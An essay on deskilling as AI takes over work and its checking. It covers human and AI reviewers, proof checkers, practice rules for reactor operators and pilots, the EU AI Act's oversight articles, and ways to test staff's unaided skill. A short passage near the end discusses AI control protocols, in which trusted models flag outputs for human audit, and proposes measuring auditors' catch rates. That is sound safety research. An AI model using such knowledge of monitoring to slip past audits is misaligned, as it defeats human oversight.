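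This is theory, and Bauer works at a compliance consultancy, which could gain from more auditing. The insurance market is also changing. Bauer reports that some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, while other insurers had started selling dedicated AI cover with limits in the tens of millions.

Courts might not enforce a very large promise. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) treats how large a commitment they will uphold as an open question. According to *The Institutional Window* (2026), a promise that works in a German software contract may be void in Britain and too costly to enforce in the United States.

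### When trained staff leave

Company C's worry is an old one in economics. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that employers have no reason to pay for training in skills that are useful everywhere, because a trained worker can take them to another employer. Workers would have to pay for such training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn.

In Singh and colleagues' model, when workers care little about how much a job will teach them, employers provide less practice than a single employer would if its staff couldn't leave. One of two identical companies can even end up training its workers fully while the other doesn't train its workers at all. In one example, the company that doesn't train earns more per worker (7.73 versus 7.47) because both companies can employ the trained workers later.

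But workers' ability to leave can also increase practice. Many companies pay standard salaries and can't easily outbid each other, so they may compete by offering work that builds skill. If workers are strongly attracted to such work, employers provide practice even in the last period, when an employer without competitors would provide none. In that case, a more capable AI leads to more practice, because the worker has more to learn from the job.

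This competition changes who gets the practice. A single employer that only wants a backup gives the most practice to its weakest workers, who have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. Employers competing for staff favour workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, since extra skill is worth more to those workers and output falls less when they do the work instead of the AI. A mid-career engineer might benefit, while the newest engineer could still get very little practice.

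### When nobody measures the loss

Company D would itself benefit if its staff practised their skills, but its managers don't know that. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes how a loss of expertise can look like greater efficiency in a company's accounts until a crisis exposes it, as happened to the accountants' employer.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, models how long the delay might be in a firm with junior and senior staff whose manager looks only three years ahead. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it has too few senior people left for the work that AI doesn't cover. The loss reaches 1.5% of its work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to handle the uncovered work falls much sooner and is down 41% by 2035 and 79% by 2050. A manager looking three years ahead from 2026 would see the savings but none of the lost output.

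The dates are speculative because Catrinescu assumes the pace of AI adoption and has no measured rate for how quickly AI absorbs experts' knowledge, although the results depend heavily on that rate. The order of events, in which a firm can lose the ability to do unusual work long before its normal output suffers, seems more robust.

Many managers know about deskilling. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they had already seen it, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. But a manager can be aware of deskilling and still not know which of the company's reviewers could work without AI.

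As AI improves, ordinary performance figures become less useful for telling careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of an AI system's errors and a careless one catches 20%. If the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, the careful reviewer's finished work is 99% accurate and the careless one's is 96%. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the figures are 99.98% and 99.92%. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.06, so an employer who paid a bonus for each point of accuracy would have to make the bonus 50 times larger to reward careful reviewing by the same amount.

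*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Fewer AI errors also make it harder for a manager to notice when a reviewer has stopped trying or can no longer do the job.

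## Which competencies are worth keeping when AI can also check the work

People have given up many skills without regret. Few bookkeepers can still add a long column of figures in their heads, and few engineers could use a slide rule. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that doctors lose old skills too, because each new generation of machines makes the skills for using the last one redundant. Practising a skill also takes time that people could spend on something else. Wood and Rebera think decision-makers should in many respects give priority to systems that free up a lot of human judgement, even though the same narrow skill may then always be lost first.

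The case against keeping human skills is stronger when AI can both produce work and check it. Organisations mostly keep people in practice so that someone can catch the machine's errors. That reason weakens if another machine can catch more of those errors for less money.

### Where machines already check well

In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support raised cancer detection and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), so nobody knows yet whether the extra detections save lives.

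Radiologists still did more than half of the reading in MASAI, but some systems work without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage. It found 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

Adding a person can make the result worse. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Margondai and colleagues conclude from a wider set of experiments that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, although many of the experiments used older and simpler systems.

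In software, AI can now do *formal verification*, which means proving that certain faults are absent. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers every input that meets the stated conditions. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

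A *proof checker*, a small program that accepts only valid steps, goes through those lines, so nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Where a proof checker can do the job, there is little reason to keep people in practice at checking each step of a mathematical proof by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. People took months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof.

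### What a proof leaves unchecked

A proof covers only the property someone specified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the software proofs are limited to 239 entry points that testers use to feed data into the libraries, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory.

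Suppose the software team has a program that deletes a customer's records when the customer closes an account. An AI system could prove that the program never crashes, but the program might still delete the wrong customer's records every time. The team could add a requirement that the program delete only the requesting customer's records. But the request might come from someone who has stolen the customer's password, or the law might require the company to keep old invoices.

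AI can also suggest such requirements, and will probably get better at it. But a proof checker can't verify that the list is complete. Somebody has to know what the program is for and what could go wrong in the business around it.

### Errors that every system missed

Contracts, medical reports and research papers seldom have a property precise enough to prove, so an AI checker has to read them much as a person would. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems, some of which were the same model run with different settings. The best system caught 71 errors, at about four cents each, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93.

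All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

A reviewer has to expect a statement to notice that it is missing, and people who have read many such papers should be good at that. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing information. But the experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of them would have asked.

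Litvak also did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. Many that matched no planted error may have been correct, because the original papers had flaws too, but someone would have to read all 512 to find out. The systems date from March to June 2026, and newer ones may do better. Litvak made the errors harder after the systems found nearly all of the first set, so 71% is not an estimate of how many ordinary errors they would catch.

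A second experiment did measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best system caught 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, and another caught 81.1% in the machine-learning papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, so a high detection rate need not come with many false alarms.

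Human reviewers also miss many problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms concerned problems that no human reviewer had raised. The AI reviewers' mistakes often came from gaps in their knowledge of a subfield's conventions or from losing track of a long set of files.

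### Why a second checker may add little

Kim and colleagues also found that criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with only 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of each paper, which may have pushed them towards the same prominent problems. Even so, a panel of AI reviewers seems likely to produce less varied criticisms than a panel of people.

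Litvak's results show how much shared blind spots matter. All 11 systems missed the same seven in 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, that figure would have been about one in 6,500, the product of their miss rates. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software team's AI checker catches 900 of 1,000 faults. The value of a second reviewer then depends on which of the 100 missed faults they catch.

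| Second reviewer | Share of all faults caught when working alone | Caught, of the 100 that remain | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system with unrelated blind spots | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| AI system with mostly the same blind spots | 90% | 20 | 80 |
| Person with unrelated blind spots | 50% | 50 | 50 |

As a second checker, a person who catches only half of all faults is more useful than an excellent AI system that misses mostly the same faults as the first checker. The team should therefore test candidates for the role on faults that the first checker has missed, because their overall accuracy could be very misleading.

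However, people who work with an AI can start to miss the same things it misses. In the British eye-tracking study of breast screening, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they saw its prompts than when they worked alone. At the rates in that study, a reviewer would miss 29 of the 100 remaining faults when working alone and 61 when working with the AI. Reviewers add most to the AI's check when they form a view before seeing what it found.

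Machines can also differ in useful ways, especially if they use different evidence. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which retrieves the papers a manuscript cites and compares them with the manuscript's claims about them. In astrophysics it caught 46.7% of planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the other models appeared to know the literature already. A Claude model caught 91.1% of numerical errors in astrophysics when it could run its own calculations and 79.1% when it could not. A different kind of tool may therefore provide an independent check more cheaply than a trained person.

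### Judging which work is worth doing

Some reviewers have to choose the better of two reasonable plans, and there may be no error to find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

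The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

These figures are rough because, with 92 pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The benchmark also treats the researchers' opinions as the right answers, although the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

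A model that excels at mathematics or coding may not be good at judging which project deserves funding, and an organisation's own experts may not be either. If the experts often disagree, the organisation would be wise to find out whose past choices turned out well before paying to preserve their judgement.

### Arguments for keeping a skill, and their best objections

The most common argument is that people provide an independent check. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and no longer writes any. Such a lawyer may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out, the kind of error Litvak's systems missed.

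The best objection to independent human checking is that skilled people often miss errors that another method can catch. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hospitals were already using. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient only about 63% of the time. Trained clinicians had used the model routinely without revealing the problem, which researchers found by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. To learn whether a checker works on average, an organisation needs an audit of outcomes more than experts monitoring its output. The argument for independent human checking is stronger for single cases in which an error would do serious harm before any audit could find it and no other kind of tool would catch it.

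People may also need to keep the work going when AI fails. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises the objection that AI will probably become more reliable, so it will matter less if later generations of doctors lack the old skills. A backup AI system from another supplier may also cost less than keeping people in practice. Suppose practice costs the software company $100,000 a year and would prevent $2 million of harm in a long outage. The practice is worth paying for if the chance of such an outage is above 5% a year. If a backup system could take over in nine out of ten such outages, the chance would have to be above 50%.

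A backup system helps less when both systems depend on the same data centre, or when the work has changed so much that neither can handle it. The company therefore needs to identify which failures would disable both. Keeping work going during an ordinary outage at one supplier is a weak reason to preserve human skills, and it will become weaker.

Accountability is a reason to keep people who can recognise a bad recommendation and refuse it. An accountable manager needs to understand the choice and have a source of advice other than the system that made the recommendation, but doesn't need every skill involved in the work. Managers often answer for work they couldn't do themselves. A hospital director is responsible for the surgery department without being able to operate, and relies on surgeons, outside inspectors and records of results.

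Finally, routine work trains the next generation of experts. This matters only if the organisation will still need those experts, so training value alone can't justify keeping a skill. Gan and Gan also point out that people can keep the ability to check work without continuing to do every task that taught them how. In medical education, for example, simulation with deliberate practice has taught some specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

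An organisation that is unsure whether it will need human reviewers still has some reason to train successors. Training a few it turns out not to need wastes some money, but if it trains none and does need them, it may have to wait years. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes deliberately giving people some tasks that AI could do, and accepting small inefficiencies, so that they maintain their skills. That seems sensible for skills that take years to learn, but hardly worthwhile for one that people can learn in a week.

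### Five questions for choosing

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about each skill:

1. How harmful is an error that nobody catches?
2. Does an independent check exist?
3. How long can the work wait?
4. How fast does the skill fade?
5. How long does it take to rebuild?

An organisation can let a skill lapse if an uncaught error would do little harm, if an independent check would catch errors, or if the work can wait until someone relearns the skill. If none of these is true, it should keep enough people able to do the task unaided.

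Whether a check is independent of the main AI system should be tested on errors that the main system has missed, because a product from another company may still miss most of the same errors. The check also has to keep working when the main system fails.

Being able to wait helps only if the organisation knows that something is wrong. After an outage, a company can stop work and retrain its staff, but if a checker runs normally and misses a new kind of fault, nobody knows to stop. For such silent failures, it is safe to stop maintaining the skill only if the harm would be low or there is an independent check.

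How fast a skill fades mostly affects how much effort it takes to keep. A skill that survives for years without use may need only an occasional test, while one that fades in months needs regular practice. A fast-fading skill can still be safe to give up if it is quick to relearn. The worst combination is a skill that fades in months and takes years to rebuild, because the organisation has little time to notice its mistake before the skill is gone.

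The answers will change as AI improves, especially those about independent checks. A company should reconsider which skills to keep when it adopts a new checker or its work changes, and it should expect to keep fewer over time.

### How a bank's protocol makes the choice

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) offers a more formal method, developed at the AI lab of the bank Santander. A proposal to automate a role must pass five tests in order. The first requires a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four each score a risk from 0 to 1: losing tacit knowledge, losing resilience, breaking future rules on human oversight, and losing the trust of customers and staff. If either of the first two risks scores 0.70 or more, a person keeps the role. If the regulatory score is high, AI does the work under human supervision. If the trust score is high, AI assists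 while a person decides. A role that passes all five tests still requires human supervision if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more.

In the protocol's invented examples, invoice entry scores 0.23 or less on every risk, so the bank can automate it. Incident triage (deciding which problems need urgent attention) scores only 0.08 for tacit knowledge but 0.82 for resilience, so a person keeps doing it. The five questions would probably lead to the same decisions, because urgent incidents, unlike invoices, can't wait.

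The two methods can disagree about work that follows written rules. The protocol calculates the tacit-knowledge score as

0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how fully people can write down the role's judgement. If it is 1, the highest possible score is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60, which always passes. But the accountants forgot how to prepare depreciation reports even though the tax rules they had been applying were written down.

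The resilience test might still have caught the problem, but one of its inputs is a yes-or-no answer to whether a manual backup exists, and the accountants' employer would probably have said yes until a client found the errors. The method also counts how many automated systems depend on a role, but it doesn't test whether the checkers miss the same errors.

The protocol does cover things the five questions leave out, including future regulation and whether customers expect to deal with a person. It also adds up decisions across a whole process and triggers a warning when AI does at least 80% of it, measured by time. This is useful because a company could have good reason to let each skill go and still end up with nobody who understands the whole process. But the warning disappears if the law requires a person at any step, even though a legal requirement doesn't show that the person has the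 necessary skill.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that experts at the lab chose the weights and thresholds and that they have no validation results yet. Nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same scores. The five questions have not been validated either, and they leave more to judgement. Their advantage is that a manager can see which answer led to the decision, and a colleague can challenge that answer.

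### A radiologist, a software reviewer and an accounts clerk

The table applies the five questions to two skills in each of three jobs. The answers are rough judgements, and a hospital or company would need to replace them with its own.

| Job and skill | Harm of an uncaught error | Independent check | How long the work can wait | How fast the skill fades | Time to rebuild | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
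| Radiologist: finding bleeding on an emergency head scan | Severe | None quick enough | Minutes | Fairly fast | Years | Keep |
| Radiologist: estimating a child's bone age from an atlas of X-rays | Usually small | Growth records and other tests | Weeks | Fairly fast | Weeks | Let go |
| Software reviewer: tracing how a change could corrupt records | Severe | Partial | A day or two | Fairly fast | Years | Keep |
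| Software reviewer: finding memory errors by eye in proved code | Severe | Proof checker | A day or two | Fairly fast | Months | Let go |
| Accounts clerk: recognising a payment request that makes no sense | Large and often permanent | Partial | Hours | As suppliers change | Months | Keep |
| Accounts clerk: typing in invoices | Small | Suppliers' statements | Days | Slowly | Days | Let go |

A radiologist may have to read a head scan before anyone can restore a failed AI system, and a missed bleed can kill the patient. A doctor assessing bone age, by contrast, has time to compare an odd estimate with the child's growth over several years and repeat the test if necessary.

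Breast screening is less clear-cut, because a programme can delay appointments for a few weeks but can't train new radiologists in that time. Since the AI also misses some cancers that people can find, radiologists should keep the ability to read mammograms unaided. They can do this without reading every mammogram twice. The radiologists in MASAI had 44% less reading but still had plenty of mammograms to practise on. A programme could have radiologists read some mammograms before seeing the AI's result.

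Software reviewers can let their skill at finding memory errors lapse, even though a missed error could be disastrous. A proof checker rules out those errors more reliably than a person could, and it doesn't depend on the judgement of the AI that wrote the proof. This applies only to the code, inputs and conditions that the proof covers. Reviewers still need to know what the proof doesn't cover, and to recognise when a program that never crashes is about to delete the wrong records.

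An accounts clerk's knowledge of the business is more valuable than the ability to enter invoices quickly, which the clerk can forget with little loss. A forged request for payment may have the right logo, amount and invoice number, and an AI checker that sees only the document may accept it. A clerk who knows that the supplier finished its work last spring will find the request strange. The clerk can phone the supplier on a known number before paying, so the company doesn't need an expert in forgery.

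Depreciation reports fall between invoices and suspicious payments. If a report can wait a few weeks and an outside firm can prepare it, a company can reasonably let most of its accountants forget how to prepare one. It should still keep one or two who know enough tax law to see that a report is wrong before a client does.

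## Rules, tests and training that keep skills in use

Once an organisation has decided which skills to keep, it has to make sure people use them. Nuclear power and aviation have dealt with this for decades, because machines control reactors and airliners much of the time and people must be able to take over. In both industries, American regulators legally require a minimum amount of practice.

### Reactor operators

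A US reactor operator's licence lasts six years, but an operator who has been away from the job can't go straight back to the controls. Federal regulations in eCFR's *Licenses* require operators at power reactors to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job.

Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague's direction before they return. The hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers, so they refresh the operator's knowledge of the plant's current state as well as their skills.

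Ordinary shifts at a nuclear plant give little practice at emergencies, so the standard requalification programme lists 27 exercises. Operators do the ones that apply to their plant's design. Twelve are annual, including a startup, a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. The rest follow a two-year cycle and include the failure of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. Operators can use a simulator for any exercise they don't do at the plant. A plant can design a different programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it.

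Every plant operator must pass a written examination and an annual operating test. The plant keeps the answers and results until the operator renews the licence, so it can see whether the operator's performance is getting worse. Few offices keep similar records for the people who check their AI systems' work.

The exercises don't guarantee that everyone practises every skill. Senior operators get credit for directing others in an exercise, so they can complete the list without operating the controls themselves. This makes sense if directing is their job in an emergency, but it won't maintain their manual skill.

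### Airline pilots

The corresponding period for US airline pilots is much shorter. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane within the past 90 days, and allows them to be done in an approved simulator.

Pilots who miss the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline is allowed to use. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and can ask for more manoeuvres first. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes such simulator sessions as a routine chore for relief pilots on international flights. Many domestic pilots also needed them during the pandemic.

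The 90-day rule doesn't specify how much of a takeoff or landing the pilot must fly by hand. A similar rule for some smaller commercial operators, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, counts only takeoffs and landings that the pilot made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

Gan and Gan describe a January 2013 safety alert in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. The FAA cited an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. In September, a joint government and industry working group also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

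Three years after the alert, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA also had little means of finding out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether they were doing so more than before.

### What a minimum amount of practice secures

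A minimum amount of logged activity is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to read the log. It preserves a skill only if the activity exercises that skill often enough.

Three landings in 90 days may not be enough to maintain even the skill of landing. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots, although even the first officers among them landed more than twice as often as the American minimum requires. Landings also give pilots little practice at navigation and diagnosis, which the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had the most trouble with.

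Airline pilots must also pass other checks, so the 90-day rule is not their only safeguard. But pilots who pass a check can still differ widely in skill, as those in Ebbatson's study did.

A software company could write a similarly weak rule. If each engineer had to review 20 changes a month without the AI checker, a busy engineer would choose the 20 easiest. Gan and Gan suggest that companies instead adopt the main elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. The company would base the minimum on how many errors its reviewers need to catch, and raise it if the reviewers failed the test.

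### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is more general. Its strictest oversight requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, meaning certain listed uses of AI and AI in certain regulated products.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

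- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the law also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

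The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Neither article sets a minimum number of cases to review without AI, a retraining schedule or a test with the AI switched off. An employer could therefore judge a reviewer competent based only on work done with the AI's help. Article 26 also lets employers organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider specifies.

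The requirement about automation bias is weak in a different way, because awareness does not prevent the bias. The AI-trained physicians in Lahore still did worse when given flawed recommendations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider that puts a warning on the screen can't stop an employer from giving each reviewer 300 cases a day.

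These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the requirements until its provider significantly changes the design.

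The same regulation relaxed a broader duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Now they must take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. A future standard could therefore still specify how to test an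 overseer's unaided skill.

### A test of unaided skill

Gan and Gan propose steps an organisation could follow to run such a test, but they have not validated these steps as a standard.

1. Name the error that staff must catch, how soon they must catch it, and what information they would still have without the checker.
2. Collect cases that experts have independently verified, and plant known errors of that kind in some of them.
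3. Have staff review new cases with the checker and without it, and count their false alarms as well as the errors they miss.
4. Score the checker alone on the same cases.
5. Repeat the test with new cases over time, and record how much practice and training each person had in between.
6. Find out how long it would take to restore the checker, train more people or bring in outside help, and check that staff can meet the target until then.

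For the software team, the error might be a change that corrupts customer records. Engineers would take old changes they know to be sound and alter some so that they damage data. The cases should resemble those reviewers would face during an outage. If the checker is most likely to fail because the software has changed, reviewers need to practise on unfamiliar code. Nobody should review the same change twice, so half the team could review one set of changes with the checker while the other half reviews that set unaided, and the two halves could then swap roles for a second set.

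Tests with planted errors measure only how well people catch the kinds of error planted. Someone who has learned to spot corrupted records may still miss a security hole. Removing one checker doesn't make the remaining checks independent, because a reviewer and a second AI system might rely on the same faulty reference document.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the team's reviewers catch 50 of 100 faulty changes and wrongly flag five of 100 sound ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, is 1.645. Gan and Gan calculate that d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 in a test of this size, so the true d′ could plausibly be about 0.5 higher or lower. At the same false-alarm rate, the share of faulty changes the reviewers really catch could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

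Adding sound changes is the most efficient way to narrow this range. The standard error falls to 0.16 with 400 sound changes and 100 faulty ones, but would still be about 0.22 if those numbers were swapped. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms, because a reviewer who raised five in 100 could easily have raised two or nine by chance.

The original test can reveal a large shortfall. To catch 90% of faults with 5% false alarms, the reviewers would need a d′ of about 2.93, five standard errors above their score. The test is much less useful for detecting a gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's main illustration, one period without practice or training would lower d′ from about 1.65 to 1.53 and the hit rate from 50% to 45%. The team would have to average the results of about 40 reviewers for a fall that small to be twice its standard error. Smaller teams could wait longer between tests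 or pool their results with other teams.

The test would also take each reviewer 50 hours, assuming 200 changes at 15 minutes each. A team could spread the changes over a year, which would give reviewers some practice too.

Reviewers will probably do better on this test than in ordinary work, because half the changes in the test are faulty and people miss more errors when errors are rare. The team can check this by planting a few faults in everyday work and removing them before release. If reviewers do well on the test but miss the planted faults, they still have the skill, and the team should look at their attention or workload.

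### Comparing people with the checker

Testing the people and the checker separately can show that human review adds nothing. Suppose the checker alone catches 80% of the faults with 5% false alarms, and the reviewers alone catch 50%. If the two drew on independent evidence and the reviewers used both fully, they would catch about 91% together. If they actually catch 80%, the company is paying for a review that adds nothing to the checker, even though its reviewers have real skill.

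Reviewers might be deferring to the checker, or they might catch only the faults that it also catches. The team can find out by comparing the faults that each catches alone. If reviewers working alone catch many faults that the checker misses, they are probably deferring to it when they use it. If the checker reports only a pass or a fail, that may also explain part of the shortfall, because reviewers can't see how suspicious each change looked.

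Retesting the checker on recent work can reveal a silent failure. A checker that scored well in January may miss new kinds of fault by June while still running. If its score fell, the team would know to rely more on reviewers.

Gan and Gan suggest the same kind of test for *AI control*, a set of methods for preventing harm even if an AI system tries to cause it. In some of these methods, a weaker but trusted model selects suspicious outputs for people to audit, and the designers assume that an audit reveals any attack. Researchers already create attacks to test these methods, so they could also measure how many the auditors catch. To catch 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms and no checker, auditors would need 6.3 times the trained skill of reviewers who catch half.

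### Measuring how fast skill fades

Repeated tests can also show how much skill people lose between them. In Gan and Gan's model, a person's skill at the next test is

share that survives × present skill + what practice and training add

A company can estimate each part by comparing people's successive scores with records of what they did in between. This is simplest for someone who has had almost no practice. If that person has half their trained skill left after four quarters, they keep about 84% of it from one quarter to the next, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

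Because test scores depend partly on luck, someone who scores unusually well on the first test will tend to score lower on the second, even with no loss of skill. Gan and Gan suggest scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to correct for chance errors in the other.

The records must describe what people did. Job titles and course attendance are weak evidence of practice, as the FAA's experience with manual flying showed.

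### A study that could separate lost skill from other causes

The Polish colonoscopy study couldn't show why detection fell. Gan and Gan propose a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which every team eventually gets the AI checker, in random order. Teams still waiting for the checker would show what happens without it over the same period.

Researchers would measure everyone's skill before the first team got the checker. They would track how much people relied on it, how much they practised and what training they received, and would regularly test them with the checker switched off. They would randomise teams that work closely together as a single group, so that habits from one team did not spread to another still waiting for the checker. Because more teams have the checker as time passes, the analysis would have to allow for general changes over time.

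A second random assignment would give extra training to only some teams. If AI weakens skill by taking away practice, those teams should keep more of their skill. The researchers would have to test what people had learned, because equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning.

The study could also show that the worry is exaggerated. If people practised less but caught just as many errors unaided, skill in that job might fade slowly or not at all. If a little training prevented skill loss, companies could rely heavily on AI and still keep staff who can work without it, at low cost.

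A single company can't run such a trial, but it can take the first step by testing staff before it installs a checker, which gives it a score to compare with later ones. It can't get that score once staff have worked with the checker for a year.

### Ways to keep people in practice

| Method | Evidence for it | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | In observational studies, pilots with more recent practice fly better by hand | Slower work, with few errors to find if errors are rare |
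| Simulation | Better than traditional clinical training for some medical skills | Realistic cases take effort to build and may leave out unusual ones |
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Can reduce over-reliance, but its effect on long-term skill is unclear | Extra time on every case |
| Rotation between work with and without AI | Mostly indirect, from research on practice and fatigue | More handovers, and staff must know both ways of working |
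| Outage drills | Reactor rules rely on similar exercises, but office work offers little direct evidence | Disruption on the day |

Scheduled work without AI is the most natural kind of practice, but it exposes people to few faults, and to fewer as AI improves. If one change in 200 has a serious fault, an engineer who reviews 20 changes a month unaided will meet one fault every ten months on average. A simulated set with 20 faulty changes gives the engineer as many faults to find as about 4,000 ordinary changes. Ordinary changes are still worth reviewing because they show the engineer what current, sound work looks like.

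The medical evidence for simulation comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite. It covers simulation with *deliberate practice*, meaning repeated, focused practice with feedback. A set of exercises may not reproduce the range of cases found in routine work, so success with one procedure doesn't show that simulation could replace the full variety of a job. The reactor rules deal with part of this problem by requiring simulators to reproduce the plant's general behaviour and have a similar instrument layout. A software team can do much the same cheaply by basing exercises on its own past faults.

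Recording an answer before seeing the AI's takes less extra time than either, because people do it during real work. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance. But the EduPanel raters, who scored every video first, still missed more than half of the planted errors. A first answer is also a small test of unaided skill. If a radiologist records a reading before seeing the AI's, the hospital gains a continuous record of that skill in exchange for a few extra minutes of the radiologist's time.

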